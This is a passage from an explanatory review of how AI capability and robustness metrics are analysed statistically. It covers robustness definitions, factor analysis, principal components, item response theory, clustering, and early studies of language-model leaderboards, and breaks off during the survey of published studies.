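# Whether AI robustness and capability metrics reduce to a few separable dimensions

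## Metrics, models and what a dimension is

AI developers and outside testers publish each new model's scores on many tests. Some scores measure how often the model gets things right when it solves mathematics problems, labels photographs or handles a simulated customer's refund. Others measure how that performance changes when testers blur the photographs, reword the problems or run the same task again. Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, so a long list of scores may contain much less information than its length suggests. For example, a model's results on twenty benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) and ten robustness tests could measure thirty different properties, or only three properties about ten times each.

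Whether metrics reduce to a few dimensions depends on how scores vary from model to model. The analyses therefore start from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per metric, where a metric is any number that a fixed procedure computes for a model. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the entry $X_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, as a percentage. The columns can also be single questions, called items, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Real matrices have missing entries because testers drop old benchmarks before the newest models arrive and seldom run new benchmarks on old models.

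Two columns correlate when the models that do better than average on one also tend to do so on the other. To compute the usual measure, Pearson's $r$, an analyst rescales each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies each model's two rescaled scores, and averages the products. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a difference in average difficulty between the tests does not affect it. If every model scores exactly forty points lower on test B than on test A, then $r = 1$, and column B adds no information about how the models differ.

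A dimension is an independent way in which models differ. Suppose that three numbers per model, $u_{i1}$, $u_{i2}$ and $u_{i3}$, together with fixed weights for each metric, are enough to reproduce all thirty rescaled columns apart from noise:

$$z_{ij} \approx w_{j1}u_{i1} + w_{j2}u_{i2} + w_{j3}u_{i3}$$

The matrix then has three dimensions, no matter how many columns it has. Factor analysis and related methods estimate such numbers and weights, while clustering sorts the columns into groups.

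Dimensions describe differences between models, so an ability that every model in the table has to the same degree does not produce a dimension. Adding weaker models may reveal one. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the model population, meaning the set of models in the table's rows. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense at all, partly because companies may release only the models that test well.

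### What the columns contain

The simplest column is capability accuracy, the share of items a model gets right under ordinary conditions. Most of the other columns measure what happens when conditions change, and their exact definitions matter.

For image classifiers, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate an average case from a worst case. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. Corruption robustness is the accuracy averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions such as fog, motion blur or JPEG compression:

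$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,]$$

Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that survives the most damaging small change $\delta$ within a budget $b$, a change that an attacker tailors to the classifier:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

A classifier can easily perform well on average and poorly in the worst case. For example, it may handle fog well and still fail on an image that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define perturbation robustness, which compares a classifier's answers on the altered and original images. The comparison doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer both times counts as stable.

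*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) classes corruptions and attacks as synthetic because they modify existing images to test robustness. A natural distribution shift uses unmodified images that differ from the training data. The standard reference point is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to collect a test set by the same procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. ImageNet-A is less typical because it includes only photographs that one particular network had misclassified.

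The usual disturbance for language models is a reworded prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) groups such changes into word-level edits, padding, added context and paraphrase. For agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds two disturbances: faults, such as a tool timing out, and harmless changes to the environment, such as a new date format.

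Consistency across repeated runs can be measured without introducing a disturbance. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the success rate $\hat{p}_t$ on task $t$, and average $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ over the tasks. An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task, or fails on all five, scores 1 on that task, while an agent that succeeds on three of the five scores 0.04.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. To measure calibration, testers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. They distinguish calibration from discrimination,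 which is the chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes.

There is no agreed list of these metrics. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, complain about the lack of unified metrics, and their working definition of robustness includes factuality, safety and fairness under changed inputs. They also list seven "dimensions" of robustness, which they say often overlap. These dimensions are headings in a classification, so they don't show how scores vary across models.

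The same goes for claims that robustness is independent of capability. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, calls robustness orthogonal to performance because a model with equally poor results on training and test data is still consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also describe their reliability dimensions as independent of raw capability. Both claims are about definitions, under which a weak model could score well on such a metric. Only a score matrix can show whether weak models actually do.

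### Four robustness numbers from the same two accuracies

Most robustness tests give two accuracies per model, one on a standard test set ($acc_1$) and one on a perturbed or shifted set ($acc_2$). Researchers turn that pair into a robustness score in four ways.

Accuracy under shift is $acc_2$. The absolute drop is $acc_1 - acc_2$, in percentage points. The relative drop is $(acc_1 - acc_2)/acc_1$, the share of the original accuracy that is lost. Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio $acc_2/acc_1$, which is one minus the relative drop, and cap it at 1 so that an agent gets no extra credit for doing better on the reworded tasks.

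Effective robustness takes more work. Its purpose is to find out whether a model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) sets out the steps. An analyst collects both accuracies for a group of reference models and converts each with the logit function, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln x - \ln(1-x)$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A straight line through the converted points then gives, for any ordinary accuracy $x$, an expected accuracy under shift, $\beta(x)$. In the definition of Taori and colleagues, effective robustness is what remains after subtracting it:

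$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

Taori and colleagues motivate the measure with two hypothetical classifiers. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted images, but they would call A more robust, since much of B's result reflects its higher starting point. We can extend the example with a weak model C, which falls from 20% to 16%, and assume that the reference models follow the line $\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = \text{logit}\,x - 0.6$.

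| Model | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 6.3% | +6.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 15.6% | −7.2 points |
| C | 20% | 16% | 4 points | 20.0% | +3.9 points |

The same six accuracies produce four different rankings, depending on the metric. From most to least robust, the order is B, A, C by accuracy under shift; C, A, B by absolute drop; A, B, C by relative drop; and A, C, B by effective robustness.

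The choice of robustness metric also affects how many dimensions an analysis is likely to find. Accuracy under shift also reflects whatever makes a model accurate on the standard test, so it tends to merge with the capability columns. The absolute drop includes $acc_1$, so a lucky run on the standard test inflates both the drop and standard accuracy. Effective robustness, by contrast, is nearly uncorrelated with ordinary accuracy among the reference models by construction, because the residuals from a least-squares line are uncorrelated with the predictor. The correlation is not exactly zero because the line is fitted on the logit scale and the subtraction is in percentage points. If an analysis using effective robustness finds that robustness is a separate dimension, that result is partly due to how the metric is defined.

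Effective robustness also depends on the comparison, because the line moves when the reference models or the standard test set change. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses the choice of test set, since ImageNet accuracy may not be the "ordinary" accuracy for a model whose training images came from elsewhere. The plain drops avoid this problem, but the shifted test may be harder. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) justifies equal accuracy as the ideal for ImageNetV2 by pointing out that people achieve it, but many tests have no such human result to compare against.

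Two metric names in this literature are easy to misread. The "relative robustness" of Taori and colleagues is the change a robustness technique makes to a model's $acc_2$, and is unrelated to the relative drop. The "Relative mCE" of Hendrycks and Dietterich is the rise in a classifier's error under corruption divided by the rise for AlexNet, an older network, so it is a rescaled absolute drop.

### Correlation, summary and cause

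In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils' results in Classics, French, English and mathematics correlated positively with one another and with their musical talent and ear for pitch. He inferred that one common function underlay them all. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models, replacing pupils with models and school subjects with benchmarks. They note that until shortly before their study there were too few capable models to do this.

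The claim that a few components summarise a set of metrics is stronger than the claim that the metrics correlate, and the claim that a few abilities cause the scores is stronger still. Spearman's inference moves from a weaker claim to a stronger one, and readers of benchmark tables often do the same without noticing.

Metrics can all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold, and still need many dimensions to describe them. If every pair among thirty metrics correlates at 0.3, the first principal component, the weighted sum of metrics that captures as much of the variance as possible, accounts for $(1 + 29 \times 0.3)/30$ of the total, or 32%. The other 68% is spread evenly over 29 further components, so a few numbers per model can't summarize the metrics well. If every pair correlates at 0.8, the first component accounts for 81%, and one number per model captures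 most of the variance.

Even then, the component only describes the scores in the table. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the first principal component of a set of tests, from "psychological g", a single capacity that explains why the tests correlate. Psychometric g can exist without psychological g, since shared training data or model size could also make scores move together.

How much this matters depends on how the numbers will be used. The summary is enough for shortening a test suite, provided that the next models resemble the current ones. A developer who wants to know how training on noisy images will affect accuracy on clean ones needs the causal claim.

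### What "separable" requires

Two properties of a model are separable if one can change without the other. Separable properties can still be strongly correlated. Height and weight correlate in people, but a diet changes only weight. So the underlying abilities may be separable even if nearly every metric depends on a large general factor.

The score matrix alone provides some evidence. Kearns borrows from psychology the requirement that tests of one ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of something else. If a mathematics benchmark correlates no more strongly with another mathematics benchmark than with a geography quiz, there is little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

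Models matched on one metric give more direct evidence. Two classifiers might both reach 76% accuracy on clean images, while one reaches 70% on blurred images and the other 55%. If many such pairs exist, and other pairs match on blurred images but differ on clean ones, the two properties can vary separately in practice. Failing to find such pairs is weaker evidence that they can't, because developers try to improve everything at once and may have had no reason to build models that would separate the two properties.

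Interventions get around this, because a researcher can build the missing models. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, a psychology paper on dividing mental processes into parts, requires one manipulation that changes part A but not part B, and another that changes B but not A. For classifiers, a more varied training set might raise effective robustness without changing ordinary accuracy. Randomly removing training images, which keeps the same mix, might lower ordinary accuracy without changing effective robustness.

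Either result alone could arise because the score that did not move was close to its ceiling or came from an insensitive test. The second manipulation addresses this by showing that the score can move. The scores still need to be precise, because "stays put" is a claim that nothing changed. An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a real change of two points could easily go undetected.

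## How the analyses are done

Suppose that testers have scored a large group of models on four metrics. Two measure capability: accuracy on a mathematics benchmark and accuracy on a science benchmark. The other two measure robustness: effective robustness to reworded questions, and consistency across repeated runs. Mathematics and science correlate at 0.8, rewording and consistency also correlate at 0.8, and each capability metric correlates with each robustness metric at 0.3. In that order, the correlation matrix is

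$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.3&0.3\\0.8&1&0.3&0.3\\0.3&0.3&1&0.8\\0.3&0.3&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two groups of metrics in this small matrix are visible without statistics, but with forty columns analysts need a procedure. Working through the small matrix shows exactly what each step does and where two careful analysts could disagree.

### From raw scores to correlations

Analysts first choose the models and metrics, ideally before seeing any results. Zhu (2026) did so in *One Capability or Many?* for a leaderboard from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zhu kept the benchmarks that had scores for at least 60 models, and the models that had scores on at least eight of the thirteen remaining benchmarks. Zhu then set aside one image benchmark with patchy coverage, which left a table of 421 rows and 12 benchmark columns.

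Adding rows to a table does not always add evidence. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. These near-copies make the results look more precise than they are and bias them towards the largest model families. Zhu's table also lists some models more than once, under different reasoning settings, so Zhu repeated the main analyses with one row per model. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats more than 100 models as a requirement for factor analysis, and many published tables have fewer.

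Some models lack scores on some tests, and the simplest solution is to keep only the models that have every score. Kearns dropped just 181 of 4,576 models this way, after looking for any link between the gaps and model size, release date or overall performance and finding none. Zhu dropped far more, because only 96 of the 421 configurations had all twelve scores, and those were the ones that had been run on the newest tests. Krakauer, whose matrix was only 42% full, computed some correlations from all the models that had both scores, as long as there were at least five. Each correlation then describes a slightly different set of models, and the assembled matrix can imply negative variances.

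The alternative is to fill in the missing scores. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses column means, which tends to pull correlations towards zero but does little harm when, as in its data, under 5% of entries are missing. *BenchPress*, the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), predicts a model's missing scores from the scores it has. This is useful for running fewer tests, but it is a poor first step for counting dimensions because the prediction relies on the overlap between benchmarks that the count is supposed to measure.

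Analysts then put the columns on comparable scales. They may apply the logit function, as in the calculation of effective robustness. For multiple-choice tests, Kearns adjusts the logit for guessing. If $B$ is the score and $c$ the score expected from chance, the transformed score is, up to a constant shift and scale,

$$B' = \ln\frac{B-c}{1-B}$$

With four options per question, $c = 0.25$, and a model that scores 62.5% gets $B' = 0$ because it is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The formula is undefined for a model at or below chance. These choices can change the results considerably. In Zhu's data, switching to logits raised the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 91.8%.

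After standardising each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, some analysts also remove a trend. Zhu regresses each column on release date and analyses the residuals, and Kearns does something similar with model size. This changes the question to how models of the same age or size differ from one another.

The last step before extraction is to compute the correlations. Pearson's $r$ suits benchmark averages, and rank correlations reduce the influence of outliers. For single pass/fail questions, Pearson's $r$ can understate the relationship. Suppose that 90% of models pass an easy item, 10% pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one. A single ability explains this pattern perfectly, yet Pearson's $r$ between the two items is only 0.11. An analyst who uses such correlations without correction will find extra dimensions that reflect only difficulty.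 The tetrachoric correlation corrects for this by assuming that each item records whether an underlying continuous variable has crossed a threshold, and estimating the correlation between the two underlying variables.

### Principal component analysis

After the first principal component, each further component captures as much as possible of the variance that the earlier ones leave. To find them all, the analyst solves

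$$Rv = \lambda v$$

Each solution has a list of weights $v$, called the eigenvector, and a number $\lambda$, called the eigenvalue. When the squared weights add up to 1, $\lambda$ is the variance of the weighted sum. The eigenvalues add up to the number of metrics, here four.

In the example, the first component weights all four metrics equally, so it is essentially the average score. Its eigenvalue is $1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.4$, which is 60% of the variance. The second component has positive weights on the capability metrics and negative weights on the robustness metrics. Its eigenvalue is $1 + 0.8 - 0.3 - 0.3 = 1.2$, or 30% of the variance. The remaining two components are mathematics minus science and rewording minus consistency, each with an eigenvalue of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. Describing each model by its scores on the first two components, instead of on all four metrics, therefore retains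 90% of the variance.

To score a model on a component, the analyst multiplies each of its standardised metric scores by that metric's weight and adds the results. For example, a model might score 1.0 and 0.8 on the capability metrics and −0.4 and −0.2 on the robustness metrics. The first component weights all four metrics at 0.5, so the model scores 0.6 on it. The second weights the capability metrics at 0.5 and the robustness metrics at −0.5, so the model scores 1.2. The model is therefore a little above average overall and much more capable than robust.

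When principal component analysis is used to summarise a table, it assumes very little beyond the usefulness of straight-line relationships. People who read the components as abilities are assuming more. Kearns shows that the analysis then amounts to a factor model in which no benchmark has any error of its own, so the effects of an odd answer format or a badly phrased instruction are counted as part of the "abilities".

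### Exploratory factor analysis

Factor analysis reverses the relationship. Instead of building components out of metrics, it treats each standardised metric $z_j$ as the product of $k$ unobserved factors plus a part of its own:

$$z_j = \ell_{j1}f_1 + \dots + \ell_{jk}f_k + \varepsilon_j$$

The loading $\ell_{jm}$ is the strength with which metric $j$ depends on factor $m$. If $L$ collects the loadings, $\Phi$ holds the correlations among the factors and the diagonal matrix $\Psi$ holds the variances of the specific parts, the model implies that

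$$R = L\Phi L^{\top} + \Psi$$

The analyst searches for the values that bring the right-hand side closest to the observed correlations. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, minimise the squared differences, while Zhu uses maximum likelihood. For uncorrelated factors, a metric's squared loadings sum to its communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain. The rest of its variance is its uniqueness.

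The model assumes that factors affect scores linearly and that the specific parts are unrelated to the factors and to one another. The last assumption is easily violated. If two benchmarks share a scoring quirk, their specific parts correlate, and the quirk can appear as a factor.

Two factors reproduce the example matrix exactly if each metric has a communality of 0.8. All four metrics load 0.74 on the first factor. On the second, the capability metrics load 0.5 and the robustness metrics −0.5. Mathematics and rewording then correlate at $0.74^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.3$, as in the example matrix.

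For the same table, the first principal component accounts for 60% of all the variance, and the first factor accounts for 69% of the variance that the metrics share. A "dominant factor" at 70% in one study may therefore be no stronger than a first component at 60% in another.

### How many dimensions to keep

The best-known rule, due to the statistician Henry Kaiser, is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1. A standardised metric has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 explains less variance than a single metric does, as *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) explains. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the rule keeps two components. If the correlation between capability and robustness metrics rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the eigenvalues become 3.2, 0.4, 0.2 and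 0.2, and the rule keeps only one component.

The switch happens when the cross-correlation passes 0.4, because the second eigenvalue is 1.8 minus twice that correlation, which equals 1 at that point. Nothing special happens to the models there. Even when the cross-correlation is 0.7, the capability metrics still correlate more strongly with each other than with the robustness metrics.

Kaiser's rule also doesn't account for chance. In a small sample, even unrelated metrics will show some correlation, which pushes the largest eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, allows for this. As *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes it, the analyst simulates many tables of uncorrelated data with the same shape as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps the first real component if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated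 first eigenvalues. The analyst then tests the following components in order, in the same way, until one fails. Horn used the simulated mean as the cutoff, which is more lenient. In the version that *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) studies, the analyst instead shuffles each column of the real table, which destroys the correlations but preserves each metric's distribution.

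The number of dimensions found depends on the number of models. Krakauer applied the shuffling version to 22 models and four benchmarks and obtained cutoffs of 1.81 for the first eigenvalue and 1.30 for the second. The example's second eigenvalue is 1.2, so by that standard it has only one dimension. With a thousand models, the second cutoff would be close to 1, and the same correlations would yield two dimensions. A finding of "one factor" may therefore only mean that there were too few models to establish a second.

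Simulation studies generally favour parallel analysis over other rules for choosing the number of factors, though it does less well on pass/fail items. *Deterministic parallel analysis* cites one study in which about 65% of parallel analysis's errors were overestimates. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found three factors in a collection of safety tests when they matched the simulation to their method of factor analysis, two when they used principal components, and an upper bound of 22 when they shuffled single items. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors by combining Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, but they say that eight is not the uniquely correct number.

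Another approach is to test whether an extra dimension improves predictions. Suppose an analyst wants to predict consistency from the other three metrics in the example. With a single index, the average of the three, the prediction explains 34% of the variance in consistency. With two numbers, the average capability score and the rewording score, it explains 64%. When the cross-correlation is 0.7, the figures are 65% and 69%, so the second dimension still helps a little, although neither Kaiser's rule nor parallel analysis would keep it. These figures take the correlations as known. With few models, errors in estimating the weights could cancel out a four-point gain. Zhu found this kind of disagreement between tests on real benchmarks, and argues that the results don't contradict each other because one test measures whether a dimension is large and the other whether it is useful.

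It is also possible to avoid a yes-or-no decision about each component. Effective dimensionality is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

It equals 1 when one component accounts for all the variance, and it equals the number of metrics when the variance is spread evenly across components. In the example it is $16/7.28$, or about 2.2. Raising the cross-correlation to 0.7 lowers it to $16/10.48$, or about 1.5. Unlike Kaiser's count, it changes smoothly as the correlations rise.

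The ratio is not a count of abilities, because its value of 2.2 exceeds two only through the two small components, which might be pure noise. Sha and Zhao, who compute the ratio from centred pass/fail scores, call it an upper bound for screening and estimate that tetrachoric correlations would roughly halve their values. They also give a baseline for unrelated scores, $TN/(T+N)$ for $T$ tasks and $N$ models. For four metrics and 22 models the baseline is about 3.4, so even random scores would not reach the maximum of four.

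### Rotation and names

Factor analysis determines the space that the factors span but not the axes within it. An analyst can rotate the axes without changing the correlations the model implies between metrics. Analysts usually look for a rotation in which each metric loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest, which makes the factors easier to name. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotations such as oblimin allow them to correlate. The table shows three solutions for the example, each with two factors.

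| Metric | Unrotated | Varimax | Oblique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.74, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.17 | 0.89, 0 |
| Science | 0.74, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.17 | 0.89, 0 |
| Rewording | 0.74, −0.50 | 0.17, 0.88 | 0, 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.74, −0.50 | 0.17, 0.88 | 0, 0.89 |
| Correlation between factors | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

The factors in the unrotated solution would probably be named "general ability" and "capability versus robustness". After rotation, the natural names are "capability" and "robustness". All three solutions reproduce the matrix exactly, so the data are not evidence for one set of names over another. Two reports, one that models have a general factor and one that they have two separate abilities, may differ only in the rotation.

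Zhu prefers an oblique rotation for benchmark scores because varimax forces the factors to be uncorrelated, which spreads any strong general tendency across them. Because the sign of a factor is arbitrary, Zhu reverses signs where needed so that higher scores mean greater capability.

Analysts use judgement to name each factor, based on what the metrics with the highest loadings have in common. Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose the names. One factor, "precision and fidelity", covers both symbolic mathematics and the scoring of summaries. The label is plausible, but a different reader could have chosen another without changing the calculation. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an analysis of a safety benchmark, makes the related point that an extra dimension may improve predictions without anyone knowing what it measures.

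### Structures stated in advance

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the structure before fitting the model. Kearns explains that an exploratory model estimates every loading, while a confirmatory model fixes some of them at zero. In the example, the researcher might specify that mathematics and science depend only on a capability factor, that rewording and consistency depend only on a robustness factor, and that the two factors may correlate.

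This model has five free numbers (four loadings and one correlation) to reproduce six observed correlations, so it could have fit badly. It fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.89 and a factor correlation of 0.38. The exploratory two-factor model had seven free numbers, even after allowing for rotation, which is more than the six correlations, so its good fit was uninformative. A one-factor model fits poorly. If its four loadings are equal, it implies that all six correlations are equal, and the best-fitting value is 0.47, which is far too low within the pairs and too high across them.

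No model fits real data perfectly, so researchers use indices of fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the correlations implied by the model are from the observed ones, and by convention values below 0.06 indicate a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which nothing correlates, and should exceed 0.95. These thresholds come from research on people. Flexible structures can also score well by fitting noise, so Hardy and colleagues refit each structure after randomly reassigning items to benchmarks. If a structure fits the scrambled benchmarks equally well, its good fit is little evidence about the real ones.

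One structure matters especially when all scores rise together. In the standard bifactor model, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) defines it, each item depends on one general factor and exactly one specific factor. With uncorrelated factors, the equation for item $j$ in group $k$ is

$$z_j = \ell_j^{(g)} g + \ell_j^{(k)} s_k + \varepsilon_j$$

Hardy and colleagues compare this structure with five others on a leaderboard.

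The bifactor model also fits the example exactly. Each metric loads 0.55 on the general factor $g$ and 0.71 on the specific factor for its pair. The general factor contributes $0.55^2 \approx 0.3$ to every correlation, and the specific factor adds $0.71^2 \approx 0.5$ within each pair. Because each pair has only two metrics, we have to assume equal loadings to determine these values.

The general factor in this solution accounts for 30% of the variance, half as much as the first principal component. The model with two correlated factors has no general factor. So the first component's 60% share does not show that a general capacity causes 60% of the differences between models, or any of them. Besides model size and shared training data, the matrix could reflect separate causes of capability and robustness that developers happen to improve at the same time. Krakauer also mentions an old explanation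 from psychology, that each test draws on many small processes and scores correlate because the tests share some of these processes. All of these explanations can account for the matrix above, but they predict different results if a developer trains a model only on science questions.

### Item response theory

The methods so far start from correlations between columns. Item response theory (IRT) starts from single answers. In the two-parameter model, the chance that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

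$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for an item with $a = 1$ and 92% for one with $a = 2.5$, so the second item separates models with ability near its difficulty much more sharply. For multiple-choice questions, a third parameter can set the minimum probability to the chance of guessing right.

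*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ability has no natural zero or unit, so analysts fix the scale by convention, usually by setting the mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Once they have fitted the statistical model, they can compare AI models that answered different questions.

The comparison is valid only if the assumptions hold. The two-parameter model assumes that a single ability is enough to explain performance, and that items work the same way for every kind of AI model. It also assumes local independence, meaning that once ability is known, passing one item gives no further information about passing another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) puts this informally as a requirement that two items vary together only because stronger models do better on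 both. A language model can violate this assumption even with no memory between questions, because misreading one passage can make it get all five questions about that passage wrong.

The multidimensional version gives each model a list of abilities and each item a matching list of discriminations:

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma(a_{j1}\theta_{i1} + \dots + a_{jk}\theta_{ik} + d_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function and $d_j$ reflects how easy the item is. Suppose that a plain mathematics question has discriminations of 1.5 for capability and 0 for robustness, that its reworded version has 1.2 and 0.8, and that $d_j = 0$ for both. A model one unit above average in capability and one unit below in robustness passes the plain version 82% of the time and the reworded one 60% of the time. Because the abilities add up, this model assumes that a surplus of one can make up for a lack of the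 other. It can be exploratory or confirmatory, like factor analysis, and the exploratory form has the same freedom of rotation.

IRT was built for thousands of people answering a few dozen questions. AI datasets often have thousands of questions but fewer than 200 models, which makes the estimates unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items of a safety benchmark in one half, and found that those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding a penalty on extreme values raised this to 68%. They then estimated a single ability for each model on each benchmark and ran an ordinary factor analysis on those abilities, which needs far fewer parameters than fitting several dimensions to every item at once.

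### Hierarchical clustering

Clustering requires a distance between metrics, commonly $1-|r|$, where $r$ is their correlation. Perfectly correlated metrics are 0 apart and uncorrelated ones are 1 apart. The algorithm starts with each metric in its own group, joins the two closest groups, and repeats. In the average-linkage version, the distance between two groups is the mean distance between their members.

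In the example, mathematics joins science at a distance of 0.2, rewording joins consistency at 0.2, and the two pairs merge at 0.7. Any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.7 therefore gives two groups. If the cross-correlation is 0.7, the pairs merge at 0.3, and only a cutoff between 0.2 and 0.3 gives two groups.

Sha and Zhao used this method to reduce the 20 categories of a function-calling benchmark, which tests how well models call software tools, to seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript were in the same group.

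The method assumes that each metric belongs in exactly one group, so a benchmark that needs both mathematics and careful reading has to be grouped with either the mathematics tests or the reading tests. It also produces a tree from any data, including random data. Because the distance ignores the sign of $r$, two metrics with a strong negative correlation count as close. This makes sense if they measure opposite ends of one dimension, but it means that models that do well on one metric in a group may do badly on another.

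### Checking on other models

The final step is to test the structure on other models, since one that describes only the original models is of little use. Sha and Zhao repeatedly split the models on a coding benchmark into random halves and compared the components from each half. The first component agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.86. The average was 0.69 for the second and below 0.5 from the third on, although eight components had passed a shuffling test. A component can therefore be larger than chance would produce and still depend heavily on which models are included.

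What a held-out test can establish depends on which data are held out. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* holds out a random 20% of individual answers, which tests whether the fitted abilities can predict missing answers for models already in the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hold out whole models, a harder test of whether the items behave the same way for new models. In that test, the gain from each added dimension shrank, while a standard criterion computed on the fitted data kept improving up to the largest number of dimensions they tried.

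Zhu holds out both benchmarks and models. To predict one benchmark, Zhu removes its column, splits the models into five parts, fits the factors on four of them, and predicts the scores of the models in the fifth. The means and standard deviations also come only from the four parts, so that the held-out models don't influence the factors used to predict their scores.

Random splits are weaker when many models are near-copies, because a model and its fine-tuned version can end up on opposite sides of the split. Splitting models by ability or date is closer to how people use benchmarks. To test a method for choosing a small, varied set of tasks, Sha and Zhao selected tasks using the weakest 60% of models and evaluated the selection on the strongest 40%.

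## Exploratory studies of language model leaderboards

Several research groups have applied these methods to total benchmark scores without specifying a structure in advance. They have variously reported one, three and eight dimensions. The scores conflict less than these counts suggest, because the groups used different models, benchmarks and rules for when to stop adding dimensions.

### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

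Burnell and colleagues analyzed published results from HELM, a suite of language tasks. They dropped tasks with many missing scores or no clear cognitive content, which left 27 tasks and 29 models from 2020 to 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. After an oblique rotation, the factors accounted for about 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, for a total of 82%.

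Burnell and colleagues named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Summarising news articles loaded on comprehension, predicting the next word of English texts loaded on language modelling, and mathematics loaded on reasoning. Some tests fit these names less well. The two tests with the highest loadings on reasoning were BBQ, which measures social bias, and TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to reason in both tests to avoid a tempting wrong answer.

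With only 29 language models and 27 tasks, the correlations are imprecise. The three-factor model also fit the data badly, with a CFI of 0.70 (the usual minimum is 0.95) and an RMSEA of 0.26 (the usual maximum is 0.06). However, a Bayesian factor analysis, which handles small samples better, put most tasks into the same three groups. The factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a sizeable general factor could underlie them.

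In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied a much larger population of models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository. They then used a clustering algorithm to remove essentially redundant models, and compared names to remove models with the same number of parameters and nearly the same name. This left 591 models. Looser filters, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

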